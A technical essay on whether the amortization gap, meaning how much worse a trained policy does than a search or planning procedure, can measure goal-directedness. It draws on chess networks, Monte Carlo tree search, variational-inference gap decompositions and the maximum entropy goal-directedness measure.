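# The amortization gap as a measure of goal-directedness in trained policies

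## Explicit optimizers, amortized policies and what the gap might show

The amortization gap is how much worse a neural network does when it imitates the output of a search or planning procedure instead of running the procedure. The term comes from statistics, where researchers train networks to give fast approximate answers to inference problems they would otherwise solve one at a time. Some researchers also apply it to networks that choose actions. A network with a small gap acts almost as well as the procedure it imitates. It is an open question whether a small gap is also evidence of goal-directedness, meaning the degree to which a system's behaviour aims at some outcome.

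A position from an online chess game illustrates the two ways of choosing. White had just moved a knight to b4, within reach of a black rook. The network playing Black was a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It rated taking the knight as the best move and Black's position as the better one. Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible continuations, rated White's position as better and put a knight move to d4 first. Black took the knight. White's other knight took the rook, Black's knight took that knight, and White's queen gave a check from a4 that also attacked the black knight and won it. Black had given up a rook and a knight for two knights. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, who trained the network, had strong players go over the game, and they sided with Stockfish. So did the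 network's own ratings, one move later. (Black won anyway.)

Stockfish reached its rating by trying moves, replies and replies to replies. The network scored each legal move from the current board alone and played the highest-scoring one. This took 57 milliseconds on average, against about a second and a half for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the training examples. The network's speed depended on computation that Ruoss and colleagues had done beforehand to produce some 15 billion scored moves, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 8,900 days.

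A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. An objective is a rule that scores outcomes, for instance 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. An explicit optimizer, such as Stockfish, computes its action afresh in each situation by comparing options against an objective. An amortized policy is a trained function that maps a situation directly to an action, and the optimizing happened during training. The term comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over many uses.

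These definitions deliberately assume little. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) defines a policy as the strategy an agent uses to achieve its goals or maximize its rewards, and describes a chess network that "instantly proposes a move" as doing a form of implicit planning. That description may be right, but the definition assumes the network has a goal, which is what a measure of goal-directedness should test.

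### How tree search picks a move

Chess programs search in two main ways. Stockfish works back from the ends of possible lines of play, on the assumption that each side picks its best reply, and skips branches that provably cannot change the answer. The other method, Monte Carlo tree search, matters more for amortization, because its output makes a convenient target for a network to learn. It grows a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are possible moves. *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes the standard loop, which has four steps:

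1. Select. Start at the root and follow branches downward until reaching a position with moves that the search has not yet tried.
2. Expand. Add one of those moves to the tree, and with it the position it leads to.
3. Evaluate. Estimate how good the new position is. In the original form of the method, the program plays random moves to the end of the game and notes who won.
4. Back up. Carry the result back along the path to the root, updating the record of results and the visit count of every position on the way.

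The loop repeats until the time or the budget of rounds runs out.

Most of the cleverness is in the first step. The search should spend its time on moves that have done well, but it should also revisit moves that it has hardly tried. A common rule, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006, picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + c √(ln N / n)

where w is the number of wins recorded for the move, n the number of visits to it, N the number of visits to the position above it, and c a constant that sets the appetite for exploration. Suppose one move has won 6 of 10 tries and another 2 of 4, with c at 1.41. The first scores about 1.33 and the second about 1.65, so the search goes to the second next, despite its poorer record. As visits pile up the right-hand term shrinks and the win rate takes over.

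When the budget runs out, the program usually plays the move at the root with the most visits rather than the one with the highest win rate. A high win rate may rest on a few lucky tries, but a move collects many visits only if it keeps doing well as the search explores it further.

AlphaZero, the program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, replaced the random playouts with a neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move (call the list p) and an estimate v of the final result. The search favours moves with few visits, high probability and high estimated value, and its visit counts yield a second, better-informed list of probabilities, π. Training then adjusts the network to shrink

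(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a penalty on large weights, where z is the actual result of the game. The first term pulls v towards the result. The second is smallest when p equals π, so it trains the network to name at once the moves that the search would have arrived at. The improved network guides the next round of searches, and so on. It guides them well enough that AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

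Without search, AlphaZero can still play chess using the list p as its policy. The same trained weights therefore provide both an explicit optimizer and an amortized policy, so programs of this type are well suited to measuring how much performance is lost through amortization.

### Direct and amortized optimization

In 2022 the AI researcher Beren Millidge brought this distinction into debates about AI safety, borrowing it from Bayesian statistics. He called the two kinds direct and amortized optimization. Millidge wrote his formulas for statistical inference. Put in terms of actions, a direct optimizer facing a situation s computes

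a*(s) = the action a that maximizes U(s, a)

where U is the objective. An amortized optimizer has a function f with adjustable parameters φ, and a dataset D of situations paired with good solutions. Training finds

φ* = the φ that minimizes the average of L(a*, f(s; φ)) over D

where L penalizes the difference between the function's answer and the recorded one. After that, acting means evaluating f. The objective U appears nowhere in the second formula. It affects the trained policy only through the examples, and I take that to be the whole reason anyone should doubt that a policy of this kind pursues U.

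With unlimited computing, a direct optimizer converges on the best action for its objective, while an amortized one converges on the best description of its training data. This is how the pseudonymous writer DragonGod restated Millidge's argument in the 2023 post *Beren’s “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation”*. A network that learns from Stockfish at 50 milliseconds a move would converge on playing like Stockfish at that speed, mistakes included. One reader of Millidge's essay objected that the contrast assumes a fixed dataset. Developers with unlimited computing could generate more examples, and a policy that had learned a perfect player's choice in every possible position would also play perfectly. The objection seems correct, and it means that the size of a gap depends partly on what the training data covered.

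Millidge argued that a direct optimizer given more compute can behave arbitrarily differently from how it behaved before, so its safety depends almost entirely on getting the objective right. He expected an amortized policy to stay closer to past behaviour and be safer on the whole, because it can only extend patterns from its data. The choice of data would then matter as well as the choice of reward. He also thought that most real systems mix the two approaches and that advanced AI probably would too. AlphaZero is one such mixture, and so is Stockfish, whose current versions use a small neural network to score the positions that the search reaches. Millidge held that people act from habit most of the time and plan when a problem is new and they have the energy.

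Several commenters doubted that the difference is one of kind. DragonGod already preferred to speak of two ends of a spectrum. A reader of that post noted that a language model which always outputs its most probable next word is also picking a maximum, and wondered whether the only real difference was that a direct optimizer has a simple evaluation function that never changes. The same reader added that a learner might acquire a direct optimization algorithm from data, in which case the trained function would contain the very thing Millidge contrasts it with. (He had allowed for this, but thought that the fixed number of steps in a network's computation made it hard.)

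Another commenter disputed the safety lesson, writing that "everything can be phrased as distribution modelling", so modelling a distribution of solutions is no reason to think a system benign. Given a dataset of a superintelligent system's choices, the commenter argued, a network could be trained to copy those too. Someone else replied that Millidge's claim does rule something out. Millidge had argued that asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 cannot work, because the model would produce what present-day writers imagine such a book to contain.

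Both sides have a point, but about different things. Searching at the moment of decision and evaluating a trained function are different procedures, and we can often tell them apart by how long they take to run. How much their behavior differs is an empirical question that the formulas don't settle, and the amortization gap is one way to measure it.

### Two senses of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. It defines a system as goal-directed towards an objective to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is optimizing that objective. In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or its right. The assumption that the mouse is after the cheese predicts its behaviour well if it reliably goes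 to the side with the cheese, but is no use if it wanders at random. This is behavioural goal-directedness, and its definition doesn't depend on what goes on inside the mouse.

Mechanistic goal-directedness also requires the system to contain a process that represents a goal and selects actions by it. Researchers look for such a process in a network's internal states, often by training a second, simpler model to decode them. A system can be goal-directed in the behavioural sense but not in the mechanistic one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that finds cheese by searching for something yellow. The mouse behaves as if cheese were its goal, but it need not represent cheese as such.

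Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither approach yields an objective measure, because the answer always depends on how the investigator describes the goal. A tennis player, for example, could be described as trying to win or as trying to win by a certain margin. The same problem arises in chess. In one game, a smaller network from Ruoss and colleagues could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that forced it in five. The training data had scored every forced mate as a 100 percent chance of winning, so the network was not trained to distinguish between the two moves. Choosing the slower mate was a mistake if the goal was to win quickly, but not if the goal was only to win, provided that the network followed the line through.

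With no search and no memory of its earlier moves, the amortized policy could switch from one winning plan to another without completing either, and it sometimes drew games it was winning. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by adding an explicit optimizer, Stockfish, to choose among the top five moves once they all scored above 99 percent.

A measure can be useful despite the worry about objectivity. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to treating such measures as tools, as long as people state the assumptions. But the worry does mean that the question "how goal-directed is this policy?" is incomplete until someone names the goal.

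People who study AI risk still want to know whether a system is goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues point out that many concerns about harm from AI depend on systems pursuing goals, and that some prominent researchers have called for building systems that are explicitly not agents. Checking whether a system meets that description requires some way to detect goal-directedness. Goals may also emerge in training without anyone intending or noticing them.

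Regulators and companies may want thresholds too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades systems on several dimensions of intentionality. The grades serve as thresholds for risk management. On the dimension of purpose, level 0 means "no goal representation; behavior purely reactive", and level 2 means that the system maintains goals within a single context. A chess network without search is hard to place on this scale because it reacts to each board afresh, yet beats most people who play it.

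### The proposal

No one seems to have published in full the idea that the amortization gap might measure goal-directedness, though parts of it appear in several literatures. The nearest precedent is *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (2020), which estimates the gap for policy networks by optimizing further from the network's output and measuring the improvement. It uses the gap to judge how accurately the network optimizes, not whether the network has a goal. It also warns that gaps are hard to compare when their underlying objectives differ, a problem that applies more widely.

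The proposal compares a trained policy with a reference optimizer, an explicit optimizer that works towards a chosen objective with a stated computing budget. Both face the same set of situations, and the gap is how much worse the policy does by that objective. A small gap suggests that the policy does what a maximizer would do, while a large gap suggests learned habits that agree with the maximizer in familiar situations and go wrong elsewhere. The rook capture on b4 fits the description of a learned habit fairly well. The players who reviewed the network's games found that it often sacrificed material for long-term advantage, and here it made a familiar type of sacrifice in a position where a short sequence of moves refuted it.

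But a weak player who was thinking hard might have made the same mistake. The proposal combines three separate questions. The first is whether the gap shows competence, meaning how good the policy's choices are by the stated objective. The second is whether it shows that the policy pursues this objective rather than another that would lead to the same actions. The third is whether it shows that optimization takes place inside the network.

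Competence is the easiest of these to measure, since the gap measures it almost by definition if the reference optimizer is strong. But competence is a poor guide to the others. A search program with a tiny budget will show a large gap, even though it only compares moves by their chances of winning.

In the behavioural sense, goal-directedness means pursuing the objective, and whether a policy appears to do so depends heavily on the situations in which it is tested. A chess network that had learned only to expose the enemy king would seem to be playing to win in every position where exposing the king wins. Conversely, a player who searches for the quickest way to lose has a very large gap when measured against winning, even though that player is pursuing a goal.

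A small gap is weakest as evidence of goal-directedness in the mechanistic sense, which means optimization inside the network. A table that lists a perfect move for every position in noughts and crosses has a gap of zero, even though it only looks up moves and does no optimization.

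## The theory of the gap, from inference to action

In statistics, each part of the loss from amortizing has an exact definition, and researchers have measured the parts separately, which is harder to do in chess.

### Amortized inference

Suppose each sentence in a collection has a hidden topic that made some words likelier than others. Inference means working back from the words to the topic. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, begin with this case because it is easy. If x is the sentence and z the topic, Bayes's rule gives

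p(z | x) = p(z) p(x | z) / p(x)

where p(x) is the sum of p(z) p(x | z) over all the topics. With twenty topics, a computer works out twenty products and adds them up. Statisticians call p(z | x) the posterior.

The posterior is harder to compute when the hidden variable is a list of numbers. A model of images might use fifty, which turns the sum into an integral over a fifty-dimensional space. When the formula contains a neural network, nobody can compute this integral exactly. Variational inference therefore replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q. A common choice is a separate bell curve for each hidden number, so q is described by fifty means and fifty spreads. An optimizer starts afresh for each image and adjusts these hundred values until q is as close to the posterior as it can get.

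Amortized inference trains a network, the encoder, to output the hundred values in one pass. A variational autoencoder pairs an encoder with a decoder, a second network that turns hidden numbers back into an image, and trains the two together.

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(q ‖ p), which is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. It measures how badly p predicts those draws, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. An optimizer can't compute the divergence from q to the posterior, since the posterior is the unknown. It can estimate a related quantity, L[q], the average over q of log p(x, z) − log q(z). The two are linked by

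log p(x) = L[q] + KL(q ‖ p(z | x))

The left side doesn't depend on q, so any change to q that raises L lowers the divergence by the same amount. Choosing q is therefore a decision with L as its objective. The encoder is to the image-by-image optimizer roughly what a chess network without search is to Stockfish.

### Splitting the loss in two

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, asked how much of the error in these models comes from amortizing. Let q be the encoder's answer for an image and q* the best answer that the chosen family of distributions contains. Then

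log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

The left side is the inference gap. The first bracket is the approximation gap, which equals KL(q* ‖ p(z | x)). It exists because even the best set of bell curves may not match the posterior, for example when the posterior has two humps. The second bracket is the amortization gap, which equals KL(q ‖ p(z | x)) − KL(q* ‖ p(z | x)). It exists because the encoder did not output the best bell curves available.

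To measure the two parts, Cremer and colleagues trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and, in a simplified form, colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Then, instead of using the encoder's outputs, they optimized the means and spreads separately for each image. They started from the model's default distribution and stopped when the objective had gone ten checks without improving. This is slow, so they did it for only 1,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 100 from CIFAR-10. They estimated log p(x) with two sampling methods, both of which can only underestimate it, and kept the higher estimate.

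For Fashion-MNIST the encoder scored −104.75 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), fresh optimization scored −100.53, and the estimate of log p(x) was −97.47. The amortization gap was therefore 4.22 nats and the approximation gap 3.06. The full results for the bell-curve models, in nats, were:

| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Inference gap | Amortization gap, larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
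| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 | 1.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 | 3.09 |
| CIFAR-10, simplified | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 | not tested |

Amortization accounts for about half of the loss on digits and almost three quarters on photographs. The amortization column depends only on the two values of L, so an error in the estimate of log p(x) would not affect it. But if the fresh optimization that produced q* stalled before reaching the best answer, the true amortization gap is larger than the table shows. The same problem arises in chess whenever the search fails to find the best move.

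The larger encoder had 500 units in each hidden layer instead of 200. Because changing the encoder also changes what the decoder learns, Cremer and colleagues ran a cleaner test as well. They kept one trained decoder fixed, which kept the posteriors fixed, and trained new encoders with no hidden layers. The amortization gap was 43.22 nats with plain bell curves and 12.86 nats when a further learned transformation could reshape them. People usually add such transformations to shrink the approximation gap, but that gap fell by much less, from 1.91 to 0.43 nats, so the extra parameters helped mainly by compensating for the weak encoder.

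This result casts doubt on inferring goals from the size of a gap. Both encoders had the same kind of objective and the same images, and one had a smaller gap because it was better equipped to match posteriors, not because it had a stronger goal of doing so.

### The gap on new data

All these figures come from the encoders' training images. When Cremer and colleagues tested on held-out images, they found that encoders overfit more than decoders, and that a larger encoder could do noticeably worse than a small one with a more flexible output.

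Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, concluded that restricting the encoder can help. One of their methods adds random noise to each training image before the encoder processes it, which forces the encoder to give similar answers for similar images. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that the ideal encoder for this training outputs a weighted average of the right answers for the training images, with the most weight on the images nearest to the new one. On test images, the method cut the total inference gap from 8.54 to 6.34 nats for digits and from 28.90 to 23.40 for a set of object silhouettes. For OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten characters, the gap rose slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56. These are total gaps from models whose decoders also changed, so the amortization part may have changed by a different amount.

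Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, isolated the encoder's share more directly. They trained an autoencoder on digits for a thousand passes through the data, during which its performance on test images got worse. Then they froze the decoder and trained only the encoder on the test images. Nearly all of the deterioration disappeared, so most of it had come from the encoder. They point out that a richer family of distributions doesn't solve the problem, because it improves the fit on the training images without making the encoder better on other images.

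As a practical remedy, Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder on an even mix of real images and new ones generated by the decoder. This resembles the reply to Millidge that developers can always generate more examples. But the generated images did not always resemble real ones closely enough, so they kept real ones in the mix. Positions from a program's games against itself may likewise differ from those in human games.

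The amortization gap therefore depends on the situations in which it is measured. Zhang and colleagues assume an encoder powerful enough to have no gap on its training data, but such an encoder can still have a large gap on other data.

### When the gap can close, and at what price

An encoder is a function, so it gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Margossian and Blei (2023) show in *Amortized Variational Inference* that the gap can therefore reach zero only if the best answer for each data point is a function of what the encoder receives. They prove that this condition holds for a broad class of models in which each data point has its own hidden variable and the points are linked only through shared parameters. It fails for hidden Markov models, in which each hidden state depends on the one before, so two identical observations at different places in the sequence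 may call for different answers. Letting the encoder also receive the previous observation is enough for some kinds of time series, but not for hidden Markov models.

Sometimes the obstacle is a design choice. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studies networks that summarize a set of n data points by averaging their features. A plain average loses information that the exact answer requires, but also averaging the products of features restores it. In the paper's experiments, the gap shrank roughly as n^−0.81 with the plain average and n^−1.75 with the fuller summary. With the same objective, going from 10 data points to 100 would cut the gap about 6-fold with the plain average and 56-fold with the fuller summary.

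The perfect table for noughts and crosses, with its gap of zero, raises the question of how far sheer memory can go. Pan, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization*, answer it for smooth problems with a single bowl-shaped optimum. Their method stores solved problems, looks up the stored problem nearest to a new one, and improves on its solution with K steps of gradient descent. With K at zero it is pure lookup. To guarantee an error of at most ε, it is enough to store a number of solutions that grows as

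(ρ^K / ε)^d

where d is the number of parameters that distinguish one problem from another, and ρ, which is below 1, reflects how fast the descent converges. They also prove that no such method can do with fewer than a similar expression, with √ε in place of ε.

Suppose d is 10 and ρ is one half. Halving the permitted error multiplies the required memory by 1,024 under the first formula and by 32 under the second. One extra step of descent divides the required memory by 1,024 under both. Memory and computation can substitute for each other, so we can't tell from a small gap alone which of them produced it.

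The same mathematics gives the proposal some support. Lookup becomes infeasible as d grows, so a small gap across a huge and varied set of situations is evidence that the policy is not just a table of nearest neighbours. Chess, for example, has far more positions than anyone could store. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because chess is nothing like a smooth bowl and because a network can learn features that make distant positions comparable without doing any search.

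### From inference to action

Researchers extend the decomposition to policies using an idea called control as inference. They define an event called success, whose probability grows exponentially with reward, then assume it has occurred and infer which actions probably led to it. This gives a posterior distribution over actions, in which better actions are more probable. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* sets this out for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. The situation replaces the image, the action replaces the hidden numbers, and the policy network replaces the encoder.

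For a single decision, let Q(a) be the value of action a. The counterpart of L is

F(π) = Σ π(a) Q(a) + H(π)/β

The sum is the policy's expected value. H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a) is its entropy, which is largest when the policy spreads its choices evenly. The number β sets how much value counts against spread. The policy that maximizes F is the soft-optimal policy:

π_β(a) = exp(β Q(a)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(β Q(a)) over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. As β grows, π_β concentrates on the best action.

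*Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* leaves the gap as an inequality: an amortized policy can score no higher on the objective than the best policy of its class. If any policy at all may serve as the reference, a little algebra turns this into an equation. Taking logarithms in the definition of π_β gives

Q(a) = (log π_β(a) + log Z)/β

Putting this into F and collecting terms gives

F(π) = (log Z)/β − KL(π ‖ π_β)/β

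For π_β itself the divergence is zero, so F(π_β) = (log Z)/β. Subtracting one from the other,

F(π_β) − F(π) = KL(π ‖ π_β)/β

So the amortization gap, measured against the soft-optimal policy, is the divergence between the two policies divided by β.

Take two actions worth 1 and 0, with β = 2, and a policy that chooses the better one 70 percent of the time. The soft-optimal policy chooses it with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.881. The divergence is

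0.7 log(0.7/0.881) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.119) = 0.116

and the gap is half of that, 0.058. In expected value alone the policy loses 0.181, the difference between 0.881 and 0.7. It recovers 0.123 of this through its higher entropy.

That recovery has an odd consequence. A policy that always takes the better action has a gap of 0.063, slightly more than the policy that gets it wrong three times in ten. At β = 2 the formula treats perfect consistency as a fault. At β = 10 the order reverses, with a gap of 0.239 for the 70 percent policy and practically none for the perfect one. Anyone who uses this version of the gap must therefore justify a value of β or fit one to the policy. (Maximum entropy goal-directedness, the formal measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose, also compares a policy with soft-optimal ones.)

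In a game of many moves, the same algebra applies to each move. The total gap is the sum of the average divergences at each move, divided by β, where each average is taken over the situations the policy itself reaches. So if a policy avoids endgames, playing them badly would not increase its gap. To find out how it would play them, a tester has to set up endgame positions.

### Missing information

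A policy may also fall short because the reference uses information that the policy doesn't receive. Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, call the equivalent loss in inference the conditioning gap. It arises when an encoder receives only part of what the posterior depends on, such as the past of a sequence but not its future. A bigger network does not help, because the encoder must still give the same approximate posterior for every case with the same input. They show that the best shared approximation is proportional to the exponential of the average log posterior. If the possible posteriors are two well-separated humps, this approximation can be concentrated between them, where neither has much probability.

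For policies, the same formula describes how a sensible agent acts when it does not know which case it is in. The logarithm of a soft-optimal policy is β times the value, plus a constant, so the best shared policy is proportional to exp(β × average value).

Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, with equal chances, and a third option gives 0.6 for certain. A policy without information about the prize's location should take the 0.6. A reference with that information chooses the right door and gets 1. The measured gap is 0.4 and the two choose differently every time, although the policy pursues value as well as its information allows. A fair test would give the reference the same information as the policy. This problem arises in chess, because the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained had no record of earlier moves, while a program that tracks repeated positions can anticipate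 a draw by repetition.

### Search error

The approximation gap has a counterpart too. In place of log p(x) put the value of perfect play, in place of L[q*] the value that the reference optimizer achieves, and in place of L[q] the value that the policy achieves. Then

perfect − policy = (perfect − reference) + (reference − policy)

The first bracket is the search error and the second is the amortization gap. Suppose that, from some set of positions, perfect play would score 0.90 on average, a search scores 0.80 and a policy scores 0.75. The search error is then 0.10 and the gap is 0.05. If a faster computer raises the search's score to 0.86, the gap more than doubles to 0.11, though the policy has not changed.

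The analogy is imperfect in one respect, because a policy's gap can be negative. In Cremer and colleagues' setting, q* is by definition the best member of a family that includes the encoder's answer, so the true amortization gap can't be negative. But a well-trained network may beat a search with a small budget, and then the gap hardly measures a loss.

A search may not always choose the best move, even after identifying it. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) gives the example of two slot machines that pay out 60 and 40 percent of the time. AlphaZero's search keeps sampling the worse machine, whose share of the N simulations shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. If the reference policy chooses moves in proportion to their visits, a policy that always picks the better machine will seem to deviate from it. This problem goes away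 if the reference always plays the most-visited move.

Where a policy has copied the search program's mistakes, the gap is zero, and only a stronger reference would reveal the error.

### How much worse, and how often different

The gap as defined so far is a loss of value. A simpler measure is action disagreement, the share of situations in which the policy and the reference choose differently. A policy can disagree with the reference in every situation and still lose no value, if their choices are equally good.

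Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0.99 and 0, and a reference always takes the first. A policy that always takes the second action loses 0.01 per decision and disagrees with the reference every time. Another policy takes the first action 99 percent of the time and the third 1 percent of the time. It also loses 0.01 per decision on average, but it disagrees with the reference only 1 percent of the time. The two policies are equally good when measured by value, but the second is much closer to the reference when measured by disagreement.

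Chess positions often have several nearly equal moves, as with the faster and slower forced mates, so a policy's disagreement with the reference will often mean little. Disagreement is easy to measure, though, because it requires only the reference's choice of move. Measuring a value gap also requires a reliable score for the policy's move, and that score depends on who plays the moves that follow, since a sacrifice is worth making only for a player who can follow it up.

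The value gap is plainly the better measure of competence, but the pattern of disagreement may be more useful for working out which goal a policy pursues. A policy that takes the 0.99 action every time has a consistent preference that the stated objective doesn't explain. Perhaps it is pursuing another goal, with little loss of value here. Taking the worthless action once in a hundred looks more like a lapse. The average loss alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so a report of a gap ought to include both measures.

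### A reference that starts from the policy

AlphaZero can play with or without search, which makes it convenient for such measurements, but its search uses the policy to decide where to look. At each step it picks the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c π(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the search's current estimate for the move, π(a) is the probability that the network gives it, and n(a), N and c are the visit counts and the exploration constant, as in the older rule. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found that this hand-made rule approximately solves a tidy problem. The visit shares it produces come close to the distribution y that maximizes

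q·y − λ KL(π ‖ y)

Here q is the list of the search's value estimates, so q·y is the expected value of choosing a move according to y. The second term penalizes departures from the network's policy π. Its weight λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the penalty weakens as the search goes on. If the value estimates and λ stayed fixed, each move's visit share would differ from the exact solution by at most (A − 1)/(A + N), where A is the number of legal moves. With 30 legal moves and 800 simulations, this bound is about 3.5 percentage points.

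The expression for AlphaZero's search resembles F. Both include expected value, but F adds a bonus for spreading choices evenly, while the search has a penalty for departing from the network's policy. A gap measured against this search compares the policy with an improved version of itself, and the search budget determines how large the improvement can be.

A hypothetical position with two moves shows how this can mislead. The network gives move A a probability of 0.99 and move B 0.01. A's true value is 0.2, while B wins outright, for a value of 1. Suppose that c is 1, that the search's estimate for A stays at 0.2, that an untried move starts with an estimate of 0, and that the search tries A first. The search first visits B only when 0.01 × √N exceeds A's score, which happens after about 580 simulations. With a budget of 400, the search never visits B, so both the search and the network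 play A and the measured gap is zero. With a budget of several thousand, the search finds the win, and the gap for a network that plays its most probable move is 0.8. If the network had given B a probability of 0.001, the search would have needed about 42,000 simulations to find the win.

Now suppose the network had put 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B. The wrong move, A, would still have the higher probability, but the search would try B on the fourth simulation, and a budget of 400 would be enough to reveal the full error. So when two policies make the same mistake, the more confident one gets the better score.

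B gets a low probability mainly because the search has no evidence about moves it has not tried, and the network determines which moves it tries. The penalty term matters less. At 400 simulations λ is about 0.05, and if the search used B's true value of 1, the solution to Grill and colleagues' problem would give B a probability of about 94 percent, despite the low probability the network assigns it. With the untested estimate of 0, the solution gives B about 0.2 percent.

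Grill and colleagues raise the same point about training, where a move's target probability improves only if the search has sampled that move at least once. They tested small budgets on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, by comparing a program from the AlphaZero family with a variant that used the exact solution in place of visit shares. The variant did much better than the original with 5 simulations per decision, but the two were close with 50. So for small budgets, the size of a gap also depends on how one turns a search into a policy.

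Frankston and Howard's own search method relies on the network even more heavily. It allocates simulations in proportion to the network's probabilities, and moves that receive none get a probability of exactly zero. This makes it over 40 times faster in many cases when searching from a single position, and it trains networks of similar quality in about a third of the time. It would be a poor reference for measuring gaps, because a move with a probability of 0.001 would get no simulations in about half of the searches with a budget of 500.

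References other than tree search can have this weakness too. To estimate the gap for policies that control simulated robots, *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* starts from the policy's own output and takes 100 optimization steps on the objective, in 100 situations that the policy reached by itself. The gaps it finds are small and have a negligible effect on performance once training is over. Starting from the policy's output makes sense because the scores come from learned value networks, which tend to be accurate near the current policy and too optimistic elsewhere. But optimizing from there usually leads to the nearest local maximum, and the paper's plots show situations with two separate maxima. If the policy is near the lower one, the estimate will miss most of the loss. Cremer and colleagues avoided this kind of dependence by starting every optimization from the model's default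 distribution.

Another worry with learned scores is that a value network that trains alongside a policy might adapt to it and come to favour what the policy already does. Cremer and colleagues found that decoders adapt in a similar way to the limits of the distributions they train with. The best Gaussians fell 1.43 nats short of the estimated log p(x) in an MNIST model trained with Gaussians, and 24.6 nats short in one trained with a more flexible family.

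Testers can reduce the dependence by giving the search equal probabilities for all moves, or by using an unrelated program such as Stockfish. Equal probabilities make the search less efficient, so its error will be larger at the same budget. The tester must choose between a strong reference that shares the policy's blind spots and a more independent one that plays worse. A larger budget eases both problems, and measuring the gap at several budgets shows whether it has settled. But in the invented position the gap would stay at zero through 100, 200 and 400 simulations, and a tester who stopped there would conclude that the gap had settled.

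## Formal measures of goal-directedness compared with the gap

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the closest to the amortization gap of several proposed formulas for goal-directedness. Unlike the KL form of the gap, MEG doesn't fix β in advance, and it accounts for how well a random guess would have done.

### How MEG works

MacDermott and colleagues score a policy in four steps:

1. Choose a utility function, which is the objective that the policy might be pursuing.
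2. Work out the soft-optimal policy for every β, including zero, where it acts at random, and negative values, where it prefers the worst actions.
3. Find the soft-optimal policy that best predicts the observed one, meaning the one that gives the highest average log probability to the actions the observed policy takes.
4. Subtract the score of a uniform guess, which is −log A for a decision with A actions.

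Trying every β avoids assuming that only optimal agents have goals. Suppose that cheese is worth 1 to a mouse and missing it −1, and that the mouse goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time. The soft-optimal policy with β = log 2 goes to the cheese equally often, so it best predicts the mouse's behavior. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. The average for a uniformly random policy is −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum with two actions.

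MacDermott and colleagues interpret these numbers as amounts of evidence. At 0.19 per decision, a typical choice by the first mouse multiplies the odds that it is seeking the cheese, rather than moving at random, by about 1.2. Over 50 runs, the odds grow by a factor of about 15,000.

Fitting β also removes a problem with units. With β fixed at 1, the mouse that always finds the cheese would have an average log probability of −0.13. Doubling the utilities would change this to −0.018 without changing the mouse's preferences. Rescaling the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change MEG. The value gap doubles when the utilities double, so a gap of 0.05 can't be interpreted without knowing their scale.

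### One term out of three

For a single decision, the average log probability in step 3 equals −H(π) − KL(π ‖ π_β). A line of algebra that is not in the paper then gives

MEG(π) = log A − H(π) − min KL(π ‖ π_β)

where the minimum is over all β. The last term is the amortization gap against the best-fitting soft-optimal policy, multiplied by β. So a gap with β left free is only one of the three terms.

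The other two can matter more. A uniformly random policy has no gap against the optimizer with β = 0, but its entropy is log A, so its MEG is zero. The earlier policy that takes the better of two actions 70 percent of the time has no gap against the optimizer with β = 0.85, and its MEG is only 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.08. When two actions differ in value, for every policy over them there is some β that reproduces it, so the fitted gap is always zero and MEG depends only on the policy's entropy.

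There is another way to write the same score. Since log π_β(a) = βQ(a) − log Z, the average depends on the policy only through its expected value v:

MEG(π) = log A + max (βv − log Z)

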